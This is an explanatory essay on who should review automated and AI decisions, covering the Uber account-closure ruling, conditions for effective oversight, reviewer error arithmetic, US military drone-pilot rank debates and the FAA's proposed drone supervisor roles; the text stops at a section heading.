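# Who should review AI decisions, and what qualifications the job requires

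## What a reviewer of AI decisions has to be able to do

Human review of AI decisions means that a person checks what an automated system has decided, usually with the power to change it. Hospitals, insurers, armed forces, online platforms and employers use it, sometimes because a law requires it and sometimes as their own policy. Legislators and managers usually require a human reviewer, but they specify much less often who that person should be.

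Uber had such an arrangement for drivers it suspected of fraud. Software checked drivers' activity against dozens of rules and flagged likely cases. Two employees on the operational risk team then decided whether to close the account, under a protocol that called for weighing other facts besides the software's output. Four drivers who lost their accounts sued, and on 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal sided with three of them on the question of human involvement. According to *Uber judgment*, a case summary by the law firm BDK Advokati, Uber did not explain how the employees had influenced the outcome, and the court saw no evidence that anyone had contacted the three drivers or heard their side. The court therefore treated the three closures as fully automated decisions, which the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts. The fourth driver lost on this point because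 Uber had held an interview before closing the account. Fountain Court, a barristers' chambers with a member who advised the drivers' lawyer, quotes the court's view that the reviews were not "much more than a purely symbolic act", although a lower court had accepted them as real.

Uber's two employees were humans in the loop, meaning people who must approve, or can change, an automated system's output before it takes effect. The phrase covers two different positions, which Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, compare to a gate and a switch. The person is a gate if nothing happens until they sign, and a switch if the output takes effect by default unless they veto it, perhaps within thirty seconds. Baum and Laux would keep "in the loop" for the gate and call the switch "on the loop", but both positions raise the question of who should fill them. A gate is not necessarily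 the safer design. Baum and Laux point out that someone who clicks "approve" on every case without judging it does not oversee anything, even though no decision can go out without the click.

A reviewer is anyone whose job is to check or supervise the system's decisions, whatever their title. Review is substantive when the reviewer can find the system's errors and changes the outcome when it is wrong. It is nominal when the organization records a review that had almost no chance of changing the outcome. European regulators made much the same distinction before the Uber ruling. Their guidance, quoted in *Some HCI Priorities for GDPR-Compliant Machine Learning* (2018), calls for "meaningful" input from someone with "authority and competence" who does not "routinely apply" the system's outputs.

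Review can become nominal without anyone intending it. One cause is automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated system's output even when other available evidence shows it is wrong. This bias becomes more likely as the system gets more reliable. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) note in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* that it is rational to attend to other things when a system performs well, and that after a long period without bad consequences this can become what psychologists call learned carelessness.

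### Five things "qualified" can mean

"Qualified" can mean at least five things when applied to a reviewer, and a person can have any one of them without the rest.

- A credential is a formal qualification, such as a medical licence or pilot certificate, that an outside body grants and can withdraw. In the United States a psychiatrist and a radiologist hold the same kind of state medical licence. Give the psychiatrist an AI tool that marks suspected bleeding on head scans, and the licence will be little help in judging the marks.

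- Domain expertise is knowledge of the subject of the decision, such as medicine, flying or a language. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied child-welfare call workers who used a risk score to help decide which reports to pursue, at a time when the software was miscalculating some of the scores. The workers were more likely to override a score when it was badly wrong, because they drew on other information about the case. They could do that without knowing how the software worked.

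- System expertise is knowledge of how a particular automated system works and where it tends to fail. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, describe a hypothetical hiring system that scores recorded interviews. Bad audio spoils its transcripts, especially for applicants whose first language is not English, and their scores can drop as a result. A technician who watches the transcription error rate can catch this and still be unable to tell a strong applicant from a weak one.

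- Authority is the recognised power to reject the system's output without needing someone else's permission. Where a factory lets anyone on the floor press a robot's stop button, a new hire has that authority on the first morning, with no licence and nobody to command.

- Rank is a person's place in a hierarchy, which fixes what that person may decide and whom they may overrule. A hospital's finance director may sit well above the radiologists on the organization chart and still have no business altering a scan report.

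A senior specialist often has most of these at once, so people may check only the one that is easiest to verify, usually the credential or the rank, and assume the others. Authority and rank are especially easy to confuse. In an air traffic control example from Gaube and colleagues, supervisors outrank front-line controllers, but a controller can immediately override an AI recommendation in their own sector without asking.

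### Four conditions for effective oversight

Sterz and colleagues, who come from psychology, law, philosophy and computer science, take the purpose of oversight to be reducing risk and ask what must be true of a person for their oversight to do that. They identify four conditions that are each necessary and together sufficient. Each can be met to different degrees, and how much is enough depends on the setting.

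Causal power is the ability to make a real difference to the system or its effects. Someone working beside a factory robot may need a stop button, while someone checking an AI tool that assesses university applications may only need to be able to disregard its recommendation and report the problem. Sterz and colleagues do not count "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that does not work or an action that everyone in the workplace ignores.

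Epistemic access means knowing enough about what the system is doing, what could go wrong, which interventions exist and what each would lead to. Reviewers can have large gaps in their knowledge and still know enough to recognise a risk and pick an action that averts it.

Self-control means the reviewer can decide on a course of action and follow through. Severe lack of sleep removes it, and boredom can too. If monitoring a fleet of autonomous vehicles is so dull that a normal person's mind will wander, the oversight fails, even if the person is otherwise capable.

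The last condition is fitting intentions, which means the reviewer has to want to reduce the risk, with proper regard for everyone else's interests. A racist who oversees a university admissions system could have everything the other three conditions require and use it to disadvantage applicants of colour. The job itself can also create conflicting intentions. A hiring manager who must both invite only the best candidates and guard against unfair scoring will meet cases where fairness means inviting people who look weaker on paper.

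Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave competence out of their four conditions. They think it makes the conditions easier to meet and maintain, and they doubt that an incompetent reviewer could be effective at all. But among the factors that contribute to each condition, they connect domain expertise only to epistemic access and, sometimes, to causal power, not to self-control or intentions. Training for the oversight role can in principle help with all four, for instance by teaching people to notice when their attention is slipping.

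A qualification can supply a good part of epistemic access, and some causal power where a rule reserves the final signature for licence holders. It might do a little for intentions, since a professional has a licence to lose, although the same worry could make a reviewer defer to the machine. The rest depends mainly on how the employer designs the job: whether the override works, how long the reviewer has to use it, how tiring or monotonous the shift is, and what else the reviewer has to achieve. Even epistemic access depends partly on this design. Radiologists who see the AI's conclusion but not the scan cannot use their training in reading scans. Seeing the conclusion first is also a problem, because a high risk score draws attention to evidence that agrees with it. Sterz and colleagues discuss having reviewers make up their own minds before they see the output. Reviewers who must file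 a report after each override may let through outputs they doubt but could not easily argue against.

Uber's employees had causal power, at least on paper, and their protocol required them to look beyond the software. But for three of the drivers, the company could not show that its employees had done so. A risk team with better formal qualifications would not have filled that gap in the evidence.

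Sterz and colleagues also use the first three conditions to define moral responsibility. Under this definition, a reviewer who has no real power to change a decision, or no way of knowing that it is wrong, is not morally responsible for it, even if they signed off on it. Employers and the public may disagree. Gaube and colleagues warn of oversight arrangements that give people responsibility without the means to prevent harm, making the overseer a scapegoat for designers or the organization.

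### Domain experts and oversight experts

Reviewers can gain epistemic access by knowing the subject or by knowing the AI system, and each kind of knowledge suggests different people for the job. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes domain experts, who have the background to judge whether an output is accurate, from oversight experts, who are trained to detect AI failures.

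A domain expert is the natural choice for judging individual cases, but some failures show up only across many cases. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) gives the example of a hiring system that selects three of ten female candidates (30%) and four of ten male candidates (40%), a difference of one person. A manager who reads applications one at a time would probably never notice the gap. An oversight expert with the totals would notice it, but the totals don't show whether it is unfair. Laux and Ruschemeier observe that this judgement is often left to the discretion of the overseer or a supervisor.

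Domain experts may also approach oversight as if it were their old job. In four workshops, Faas and colleagues gave people from psychology and computer science 20 minutes to check an AI's marking of 82 student answers, or about 15 seconds an answer. Participants often tried to check every answer, and found this ineffective and frustrating. They had a better experience when they worked out the AI's strengths and weaknesses and used them to decide where to look for errors. This suggests that subject experts quickly feel the lack of system expertise, but the workshops were about designing interfaces and do not show which kind of expert catches more errors.

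Gaube and colleagues would use two kinds of reviewer. In their hospital example, a senior radiologist audits diagnoses while clinical safety officers watch for drift, the change in an AI system's performance over time. That seems right if an organization can pay for two posts. If it will pay for only one, the choice should depend on whether the system's likely errors can be seen in a single case or only in a pattern across many cases.

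### When review reduces errors

Whoever gets the job, simple arithmetic determines whether they improve matters. Suppose the system gets a share *e* of its decisions wrong. The reviewer catches and corrects a share *c* of those errors, and wrongly overturns a share *f* of the outputs that were correct. Two kinds of error remain, the ones the reviewer missed and the ones the reviewer introduced:

final error rate = *e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*f*

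Review helps only if this is lower than *e*, which simplifies to:

*ce* > *f*(1 − *e*)

The reviewer has to remove more errors than they add. As an illustration, a reviewer of 1,000 decisions might catch 60% of the errors and wrongly overturn 2% of the correct outputs.

| | System makes 50 errors | System makes 10 errors |
|---|---|---|
| Errors the reviewer corrects | 30 | 6 |
| Errors the reviewer misses | 20 | 4 |
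| Correct outputs the reviewer overturns | 19 | about 20 |
| Errors after review | 39 | about 24 |

Review reduces the weaker system's errors from 50 to 39, but the same reviewer, working equally well, more than doubles the better system's errors. This person's review reduces errors only when the system's error rate is above *f*/(*c* + *f*), or about 3.2%. To be useful with the better system while still catching 60% of its errors, they would have to overturn no more than about 6 of its 990 correct outputs, instead of the 20 they overturn now. The skill a reviewer needs therefore depends on how good the system is and can change with a software update, unlike the fixed standard set by a licence examination.

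Managers cannot learn any of this from the override rate, the share of a system's outputs that reviewers change or reject. It is 4.9% in the first column and 2.6% in the second, and neither figure shows whether the overrides were right. *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026), a paper about combining the answers of AI models, uses the same accounting and adds a category for overrides that replace one wrong answer with another. A doctor who replaces the AI's wrong diagnosis with another wrong one has noticed the error but not corrected it, so *c* should count only errors that the reviewer corrects.

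The formula also gives every error the same weight. If the 6 corrected errors are missed brain haemorrhages and the 20 new ones are unnecessary repeat scans, most people would still want the review. With these numbers, the review is worth having if a missed haemorrhage is more than about 3.3 times as bad as an unnecessary repeat scan.

Reviewers may catch fewer than 60% of errors. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites an experiment by Biro and colleagues in which physicians caught only about a quarter to a third of the errors planted in AI-drafted messages to patients. With *c* at 30% and *f* still at 2%, review would increase the weaker system's errors from 50 to 54.

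A person's *c* and *f* can also change. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) reports image-labelling experiments in which people missed a larger share of targets and raised fewer false alarms when targets were rare. In one experiment, where 10% of cases contained targets, the individual miss rate was above 50%. If reviewers behave the same way, both *c* and *f* will gradually fall as a system improves, until the reviewer approves almost everything and the review exists in name only.

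Money does not easily fix this. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) proves that if an employer pays reviewers only for the accuracy of the final output, the cost of getting any effort out of them grows without limit as the AI gets more accurate. When the AI is nearly always right, careful and careless reviewers turn in almost the same results, so only an enormous accuracy bonus would make care worth the effort.

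## Officers or enlisted personnel: who flies US military drones

The US armed forces have disagreed since the 1990s about who should operate drones. The Army gave the job to enlisted soldiers and the Air Force kept it for officers, even though the two services later flew similar aircraft in the same wars. Software now does much of the flying on some of these aircraft, so their operators increasingly supervise an automated system, and the argument about rank now extends to that work.

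American military personnel are enlisted members, warrant officers or commissioned officers. Enlisted members make up most of the force and do most of its hands-on work, and senior ones, such as sergeants, also lead small teams. Commissioned officers, from lieutenants to generals and admirals, usually have a university degree, and their commission gives them legal authority to command. Warrant officers rank between these two groups. They are technical specialists who can spend a whole career on one kind of machine, while commissioned officers usually move on to command posts. The Air Force had no warrant officers for most of the drone era. The last one retired in 1980, according to *Air Force Remotely Piloted Aircraft Warrant Officers* (Coonrad, 2012). The Air Force brought the rank back in 2024, for information technology and cyber work.

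An Air Force drone pilot was traditionally a commissioned officer who held pilot wings and had the final say over the aircraft. The Air Force expected the same person to have all three, and most of the dispute is about whether that is necessary.

Rafnson (2010), in *Enlisted or Officer Drone Pilots?*, traces the Air Force rule that officers fly drones to the mid-1990s, when the chief of staff had seen the Army's troubles with drones and ordered officer instructor pilots to fly the Air Force's first ones. The Army had started with small remote-controlled aircraft at Fort Huachuca in Arizona and kept enlisted operators as the aircraft grew. Matwick (2017), in *AF RPA Training*, compared Army training for the Gray Eagle with Air Force training for the Reaper, two large drones from the same manufacturer. An Air Force general had told the Senate in 2016 that these were "totally different systems".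 Matwick, who had flown Reapers, thought the two services used similar aircraft in the same airspace for the same customers, and concluded that service culture explained most of the remaining difference.

### The Global Hawk experiment

The Air Force began to reconsider who should fly drones because it was short of pilots. Coonrad describes a target of 65 round-the-clock drone patrols for 2013, 1,200% more than when the war in Afghanistan began. The service needed 1,350 drone pilots by then and had 600 in mid-2010. In January 2008 it had stopped drone pilots from leaving their posts, including those who had expected to return to a cockpit after three years. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Putting the Pilot in the RPAs* recounts that in September 2008 the chief of staff assigned 100 new pilot graduates a year straight to drones and set up a trial for people with no pilot training.

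The trial led to a permanent course. By 2012 it was turning officers with no flying background into drone pilots in about six months, with a little time in a light aircraft and 36 simulator missions. Trainees needed a degree, but it could be in any subject. The shortage had forced the Air Force to relax its requirements, and it dropped flying experience first while still requiring a commission.

By September 2015 the chief of staff was weighing whether to let enlisted members fly as well. *Enlisted pilots?* (Losey, 2015) reported that even the Air Force's senior enlisted leaders disagreed about it. On 17 December the Air Force announced that it would train enlisted pilots, but only for the RQ-4 Global Hawk, an unarmed surveillance drone. Officers would continue to fly the armed Predator and Reaper. The U.S. Air Force's *AF introduces enlisted Global Hawk pilots* said that the new pilots would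 work under rated officers, who hold an aviation qualification, and that the results would help decide whether enlisted pilots could fly other aircraft.

The programme's first three enlisted pilots, all sergeants, graduated in May 2017. They had trained alongside officers for almost a year, starting with solo flights in a light aircraft, and one was among the two distinguished graduates in a class of 20. The commander of the training squadron said that officers and enlisted students took exactly the same course. The Air Force then planned to have more than 100 enlisted pilots within four years, according to Air Education and Training Command's *EPIC accomplishment for Air Force's newest pilots*. In September 2019 an all-enlisted crew launched and recovered a Global Hawk from a base in the United Arab Emirates. As late as August 2021 JoAnne Bass, the Air Force's most senior enlisted member,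 called the enlisted pilots "masterful" and talked of expanding the programme, according to TWZ's *Enlisted Pilots Operating Global Hawk Drones Could Soon Be A Thing Of The Past*.

Three months later, on 29 November, Bass and the chief of staff, General Charles Brown, wrote to the pilots about winding down the enlisted pilot program. It had about 75 pilots, short of its goal of 100 by 2020. The Air Force was asking Congress to let it drop 24 of its 31 Global Hawks. C4ISRNet's *Air Force previews plan to phase out enlisted drone pilots* reports that the letter offered Officer Training School to pilots who wanted to keep flying drones and were eligible for a commission. Others could take enlisted aircrew jobs, such as loadmaster, return to their old field, or retrain.

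This did not happen for many of the pilots. In a draft complaint that Air Force Times obtained in 2022, they described waiting eight months before anyone asked which jobs they preferred. Some who met the criteria for a commission applied and were immediately refused. The Air Force then offered nearly 60 other careers, mostly in understaffed computing and communications fields, but many of the pilots were too senior for most of them. Bass said that someone had moved the group into the normal reassignment process after the letter went out, that this "was not the intent", and that every pilot would get the original options. By then the fleet had shrunk from 36 aircraft to 10, which were due to retire in 2027.

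### What ended the experiment

Poor performance is the least likely explanation. No official gave it as a reason, and Bass praised the pilots shortly before the letter. Public praise is weak evidence, though, and the training results of three people are little guide to how 75 performed over four years. A proper test would have compared errors by officer and enlisted crews on the same aircraft and missions.

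The aircraft's retirement is enough to explain why these particular jobs disappeared. The Air Force thought the Global Hawk would not survive against modern air defences and expected satellites and other aircraft to collect the same information. *Air Force opens door for select few from the enlisted ranks* (Roza, 2021) reports that the service had been trying to get rid of the drone since 2012. That was three years before it chose the Global Hawk for the enlisted programme. Officially, the Air Force chose it because it had the most stable community of crews, but an experiment on an aircraft the service already wanted to get rid of was always likely to be temporary.

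Most likely, the Global Hawk's retirement removed the enlisted pilots' jobs, and a preference for officer pilots prevented anyone from creating similar ones on other drones. An officer who lost a Global Hawk post could go to a Reaper squadron at the same rank, but a sergeant with the same training had to become an officer first. Air Force Times reports that some enlisted pilots got permission to seek a commission on condition that they stayed in drones, so the Air Force evidently still wanted them to fly, but as officers.

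### Why rank might matter to a drone crew

There may have been good reasons for that preference. Katherine Kuzminski, a military personnel researcher at the Center for a New American Security, told Roza that legal authority, training costs and tradition explain the officer rule. Pilots may have to make consequential decisions deep in enemy territory or with nuclear weapons on board, and officers have more latitude to make them. Officers also tend to serve longer, which matters if training a pilot costs between $600,000 and $2.6 million.

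The training-cost argument is weaker for drones. Coonrad gives the same two figures, but for training airlifter pilots and fighter or bomber pilots. The six-month drone course costs far less, so the Air Force loses less when a drone pilot leaves early.

The legal argument isn't decisive either. Enlisted soldiers have long operated armed drones in the Army. *Enlisted RPA Pilots* (Patterson, 2017) quotes the Air Force's own flight rules, which make the pilot in command the final authority over the aircraft "regardless of rank", so on paper a sergeant serving as pilot in command already has that authority.

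Dave Blair, a Predator pilot who also trained as a political scientist, argued in *Stripes to Stars* (2015) that drone pilots make independent decisions about lethal force and are legally liable for them. He thought anyone with that liability should have matching authority over the crew, the aircraft and the mission, which a commission provides. An enlisted pilot would do the work of a lieutenant or captain with the same liability but less authority, and for about half a captain's pay. Blair considered this an insult to enlisted people, whom he admired. He wanted the Air Force to send experienced enlisted crew members to Officer Training School before making them pilots.

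Blair also thought that a drone pilot needs rank more than the pilot of a crewed aircraft does. Many people can tell a drone crew what to do over its communications link, and the pilot has to resist their interference. Blair describes a lieutenant named Justin who was preparing a difficult strike when the air operations centre tried to hurry it. Justin refused to be rushed, and the strike succeeded.

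This argument is better than the legal one because it concerns whether people can use the authority they have on paper. A reviewer with a working override may still give way when someone senior wants the job done. But Justin's story is only partly about rank. As a lieutenant, he was near the bottom of the officer ranks, and many people in an operations centre would have outranked him. Two years earlier he had been a sergeant with the highest qualification available to a Predator camera operator, and Blair credits that experience with preparing him to fly and lead. Perhaps he would have stood firm as a sergeant too. To find out how much a commission helps people stand firm, the Air Force would have to compare how often sergeants and lieutenants give way under the same pressure.

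Blair predicted that the Air Force would drop its enlisted pilots once it no longer needed them, as it had dropped those of the Second World War. It began to do so about six years after his prediction, although the cause was a shrinking fleet rather than the surplus of officers he had in mind. He also expected few volunteers, because a straw poll in his own unit had found little interest, but more than 800 people applied.

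### Risk and the crash figures

Rafnson, an Air Force major, argued that officers should fly the Air Force's drones because they posed greater risks than the Army's and so needed more qualified pilots. In 2010, 83% of the Air Force's larger drones carried weapons, compared with 13% of the Army's. The Air Force's were also heavier and faster, and they flew higher, in airspace where crews had to coordinate with many other aircraft.

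He supported this with the statistic that Army drones crashed 3.6 times as often as Air Force drones. He got that figure by taking the mishap rates of three aircraft types for each service from a Defense Department chart and adding them up.

| Drone | Service | Wingspan (feet) | Serious mishaps per 100,000 flight hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow | Army | 14 | 375 |
| Hunter | Army | 34 | 95 |
| I-Gnat-ER | Army | 56 | 26 |
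| Global Hawk | Air Force | 131 | 46 |
| Predator | Air Force | 55 | 45 |
| Reaper | Air Force | 66 | 47 |

The Army's bad total comes mostly from the Shadow, a far smaller aircraft than anything in the Air Force's half of the table. The closest match between the services is the Army's I-Gnat-ER and the Air Force's Predator, which had almost the same wingspan and top speed. The I-Gnat-ER's rate was lower, at 26 against the Predator's 45. The Army had only 25 I-Gnat-ERs, so this hardly proves that enlisted operators were safer, but the table doesn't establish that officers were safer either. Rafnson acknowledged that service culture might be part of the explanation, since an Air Force chief of staff had once accused the Army of treating its drones like trucks.

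His argument also confuses two meanings of "qualified", being a skilled operator and holding a commission. More dangerous aircraft require more skilled operators, but a commission does not measure flying skill, and the Air Force was already giving wings to officers who had never flown before.

### Cheaper pilots, and pilots who stay

Coonrad, also an Air Force major, proposed warrant officers as a middle course. The Army already relied on them for much of its aviation. He calculated that if two-thirds of the Air Force's drone pilots were warrant officers, the service would save about $13.4 million a year in personnel costs, and more later in pensions. The annual saving is small, about 0.05% of the $28.9 billion that the Air Force expected to spend on personnel in 2013. With 1,350 pilots in total, it would be roughly $15,000 for each post held by a warrant officer.

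Blair objected to saving money this way. He thought lower pay for the same work would also drive people out, because contractors would readily hire pilots the Air Force had trained. His objection is weaker for warrant officers, who have more pay and standing than sergeants and a career built around technical work.

The Navy chose warrant officers to operate the MQ-25 Stingray, an uncrewed tanker that will refuel fighters from aircraft carriers. According to the U.S. Navy's *737X Fact Sheet*, operating the aircraft from a carrier is complex enough to need specialists instead of pilots borrowed from other aircraft, and warrant officers can serve consecutive tours in the same job. Rafnson had treated complexity as a reason to use commissioned officers, but the Navy treated it as a reason to use people who would stay in the job. The Navy's reasoning is persuasive if the hard part of the job is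 knowing one system thoroughly.

The Navy plans about 450 warrant officer posts for operating the MQ-25 drone. The U.S. Navy's *Program Authorization 106A* (2025) requires applicants to have a two-year college degree and be between 18 and 32 years old. Training takes an estimated 15 to 18 months, a little less than for the Navy's other aviators. The Navy reserved the squadron's leadership posts for commissioned aviators from other aircraft, so the officers in charge will have less training specific to the MQ-25 than the warrant officers they command.

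This arrangement is still fairly new. The first four graduates received their wings in May 2023 (Chief of Naval Air Training, *First four designated air vehicle pilots earn wings of gold*, 2023). In April 2026, Navy and Boeing air vehicle pilots controlled the production MQ-25A's first flight, a two-hour test (Naval Aviation News, *MQ-25A Stingray Achieves Successful First Flight, Advances Future of Naval Aviation*, 2026). By November, the Navy was still preparing for the first tests on a carrier (Aviation Week, *Boeing, U.S. Navy Look To Future Of MQ-25 As Carrier Tests Loom*). Nobody will know for some years whether the warrant officers stay in the job as planned.

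### Does flying experience make a better drone operator?

The services could settle part of this dispute by measuring who operates drones well. Aviation Today (2005) reported on an Air Force Research Laboratory study of basic Predator flying, which found that 150 to 200 hours of flight time were enough for most pilots to learn the hand-eye skills for simple manoeuvres and landings. Highly experienced pilots did not do significantly better on these simulated tasks than less experienced ones.

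Experience in crewed aircraft may even make flying a drone harder. These pilots rely on their sense of balance and peripheral vision, especially when landing, and a drone operator at a screen can use neither. The magazine cites evidence that experienced pilots may have to unlearn this reliance.

These findings suggest that some flying experience helps with the basic handling of a drone, but that thousands of hours in a fighter add little more. They don't support putting a complete beginner at the controls, and a simulated landing tests little of the judgement needed in combat. The magazine also reports an Air Force finding that experienced military pilots made as many errors as enlisted operators with no previous flight training. That counts against the idea that a pilot's judgement automatically carries over to drones, although the error counts are hard to compare if one group had harder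 missions.

A later experiment came closer to testing supervision. Wheatcroft, Jump and colleagues (2017), in *Unmanned aerial systems (UAS) operators' accuracy and confidence of decisions*, recruited 60 people, including professional pilots, private pilots and video game players. Each made 21 decisions during a simulated civilian cargo flight, at three levels of danger. The researchers tested how accurate people were and whether their confidence matched their accuracy.

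In a simulated cargo flight, professional pilots and gamers were the most confident in their decisions. The gamers' confidence tracked their accuracy consistently at every level of danger, and they were less overconfident overall, according to Space War's *Do video game players make the best unmanned pilots*. A supervisor needs to know when to doubt their own judgement as well as the machine's, because someone who feels equally sure of good and bad decisions will overturn correct outputs and let wrong ones through. The result does not mean that gamers made the best decisions, since well-calibrated confidence is not the same as accuracy, and the simulation carried none of the legal or moral weight of a strike.

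All three groups were more confident in decisions that the aircraft's system controlled than in those where they stepped in manually. That confidence was reasonable if the system was more reliable. Otherwise, the participants were showing early automation bias, which the professional pilots' training had not prevented.

### From steering to supervising

In 2010 Rafnson could still argue that drones needed someone with a pilot's manual flying skills. People watching the video often wanted the aircraft directly over its target, but a design flaw made the camera swing wildly if it pointed straight down, and a steep bank cut the satellite link. The autopilot could not handle this, so the pilot had to fly a sideways slip at a carefully judged angle, with the engine idling to reduce noise, while talking to other aircraft to avoid a collision.

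As automation takes over such manoeuvres, hand-flying skill matters less. But a supervisor still has to understand weather, airspace rules and what nearby aircraft are likely to do, and notice when the automation gets one of these wrong.

Patterson, a drone pilot in the Air National Guard, used this change to propose a way to settle the argument over rank. Enlisted pilots would fly individual Reapers, and an officer would command several of them at once, setting the mission's aims and taking responsibility for the results. As automation improved, the aircraft would fly themselves. The officer would no longer be a pilot, and enlisted specialists would monitor the aircraft's health, the communications and the airspace clearances.

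The proposal would split authority and technical skill, which the Air Force had always combined in one person, between an officer and enlisted specialists. The officer would also lack much of the information the specialists have. If a specialist sees that an aircraft's position reading is wrong, the officer has to hear about it, understand it and act in time. An officer commanding three aircraft might manage that easily on a quiet day but struggle when two of them have problems at once. Patterson acknowledged that the Air Force had no procedures for the role and would need war games and flight tests to develop them. Those tests should also try letting the specialist pause an aircraft without asking, since the specialist will often see the fault first.

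The Army still has enlisted soldiers fly its drones and has recently broadened their job. In 2026 it was merging its drone operators and drone repairers into a single specialty called 15X. Small Wars Journal's *US Army Announces Job Specialty Changes Affecting Air Defense* (2026) explains that older drones such as the Shadow needed separate specialists, while one soldier can both fly and maintain most small drones. *The Army's new drone-first soldiers are already graduating from training school* (Nieberg, 2026) reports that recruits take a 15-week course at Fort Huachuca and that more than 250 had graduated by the end of August. The Army also replaced the operators' flight physical with a less specialised medical test.

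The merger may help with supervision, because someone who repairs an aircraft learns how it breaks. But that knowledge goes out of date quickly. Colonel Michael Gourgues, whose brigade runs the training, told Nieberg that he has to cover about 30 kinds of drone and that his instructors revise the course for every class. They try to teach soldiers to learn an unfamiliar drone within hours. A certificate earned on last year's equipment would be a poor guide to whether someone can spot faults in current drones. Gourgues still thought some aviation knowledge lasts, and the Army kept the specialty in its aviation branch because the largest drones share airspace with jets and helicopters.

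The Air Force's newest drones are called Collaborative Combat Aircraft, semi-autonomous jets designed to fight alongside crewed fighters. Scanlon (2026) reported in *US Air Force awards first CCA production contracts to General Atomics, Anduril* that the first ones went into production in June 2026. That October, Stassis (2026) described in *US Air Force F-22 pilot controls unmanned FQ-44 in flight* how the pilot of an F-22 fighter gave one of them high-level directions instead of steering it. Fighter pilots are officers, so this arrangement keeps the old rule that pilots must be officers, and no one has to argue for it. The supervisor has the rank, pilot training and authority, but must also fly a fighter while directing the drone.

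Former Air Force secretary Frank Kendall thinks simulations and exercises will be the key to building operators' trust in collaborative combat aircraft (CCAs), according to *Trust between operators, CCAs starts with simulations* (Stassis, 2026). Simulations could also teach pilots when to withhold trust, if the simulated drones sometimes fail in realistic ways. Pilots who practise only with drones that behave perfectly will learn to stop checking them.

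Even a pilot who knows what to look for needs time to check a drone's decisions. In December 2026 Lieutenant General Luke Cropsey, a senior Air Force acquisition official, warned that operators already face more information than they can handle in real time. Trevithick (2026), in *Pilots 'Risk Drowning In Data' When Controlling Future CCA Drones*, reports Cropsey's view that the service must simplify a very complex battle for the person who decides what to shoot, much as a phone hides its electronics behind a touchscreen. Pilots do need something like that, but a simple display omits most of the data. If it omits the detail that would have revealed the drone's mistake, a pilot of any rank will probably approve the mistake.

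## Whether commercial drone supervisors need a pilot certificate

Civilian drone regulators in the United States face a similar choice, but about licences instead of rank. Anyone who flies a small drone for business today needs a certificate from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), or supervision by someone who has one. In August 2025 the FAA proposed a rule that would let people without a certificate supervise drones that are more automated, some weighing as much as 1,320 pounds.

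### From Part 107 to Part 108

The FAA finalized the current rule, Part 107 of the federal aviation regulations, in 2016 for drones of up to 55 pounds, according to Knobbe Martens' *Proposed FAA Rule to Allow Drone Operations Beyond Visual Line of Sight*. Each flight has a remote pilot in command, who is personally responsible for its safety. To get a remote pilot certificate, a person must be at least 16 and pass a written exam on topics such as airspace, weather and emergency procedures. The FAA does not test flying skill. FLYING's *FAA Takes First Crack at Drone Regulations* reported that the agency's early proposal for small drones also relied on a knowledge exam. Part 107 pilots must keep the drone in sight unless the FAA grants a waiver.

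The proposed rule, Part 108, would let companies routinely fly drones beyond anyone's sight, at or below 400 feet, for deliveries, farming, surveying and other work. Software would do most of the flying. The FAA's *BVLOS Fact Sheet* (BVLOS means "beyond visual line of sight") describes two new jobs. An operations supervisor would be responsible for the overall safety and security of the company's flights and for making sure its staff are properly trained. Flight coordinators would watch the flights and intervene if one became unsafe. Neither would need an FAA pilot certificate.

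Baum and Laux would call a flight coordinator a switch rather than a gate, because the drone carries on unless the coordinator stops it.

The rule is not yet final. Ryan (2026), in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*, reported on 3 December that the White House had been reviewing the final version since 10 July and that the law required the FAA to issue it by 7 December. Until the FAA publishes the text, the public cannot know whether it has kept the two posts as proposed. In January, the FAA reopened the comment period only for questions about right-of-way and devices that broadcast an aircraft's position, which weakly suggests that it was not rethinking the personnel rules.

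### What would replace the licence

The FAA decided that pilot certification did not suit the "envisioned UAS [unmanned aircraft systems] and operations" under the new rule. The Transportation Trades Department, a coalition of 39 unions, quotes and disputes this reasoning in *FAA Must Prioritize Safety When Allowing "Beyond Visual Line of Sight" Commercial Drones* (2025). A traditional pilot sits in the aircraft, looks out for other traffic, talks to air traffic control and monitors the instruments. As the unions summarize the FAA's argument, a drone has nobody on board to do these things, so nobody needs to be certified for them. The unions reply that the person on the ground still has many of the same duties, at least in part.

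The FAA would instead rely partly on safeguards in the aircraft. Manufacturers would have to design and test drones to industry standards that the FAA accepts. The drones would automatically avoid aircraft that broadcast their position, and specialized data services could help keep drones apart. When the proposal came out, FAA administrator Bryan Bedford talked about common standards, compliant vehicles and surveillance, according to FLYING's *Breaking Down the BVLOS Drone Proposal*.

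Other safeguards apply to the company. It would need FAA approval for each area it flies in, and would have to teach its staff general aviation knowledge and how their particular aircraft works. Lower-risk companies would get a permit, which the FAA could issue quickly. Companies with bigger fleets or with heavier or faster drones would need an operating certificate. They would have to set up a training programme and a safety management system (a formal process for finding and reducing hazards), and accept closer FAA oversight.

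The government's only check on individual supervisors and coordinators would be vetting by the Transportation Security Administration, in some cases with fingerprints and a criminal records check. Coordinators would not have to show a federal agency that they understand weather.

There is a good argument for regulating the company, because most of what makes oversight work depends on how the employer designs the job. A licence does not stop an employer from giving one tired person too many drones. If the FAA can take away the company's right to fly, it can punish the employer for setting up the job that way. But the proposal makes only modest use of this power. The Pilot Institute, a company that trains drone pilots, pointed out that coordinators could work a 14-hour duty day with no limit on how much of it they spend supervising flights. DroneXL, which reported the comment, contrasts this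 with the eight-hour flight limit for charter pilots who fly alone.

Relying on the company creates a conflict of interest, because it would train the coordinators, decide whether the training had worked, and earn money from the flights. In a one-person business, one person would do all three. *The BVLOS Rulemaking* (Nilsson, 2025) notes that the proposal exempts sole operators from several of the safety management requirements. An external exam would be most useful for these operators, because they have no colleagues who could notice gaps in their knowledge.

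### A licence or a training standard

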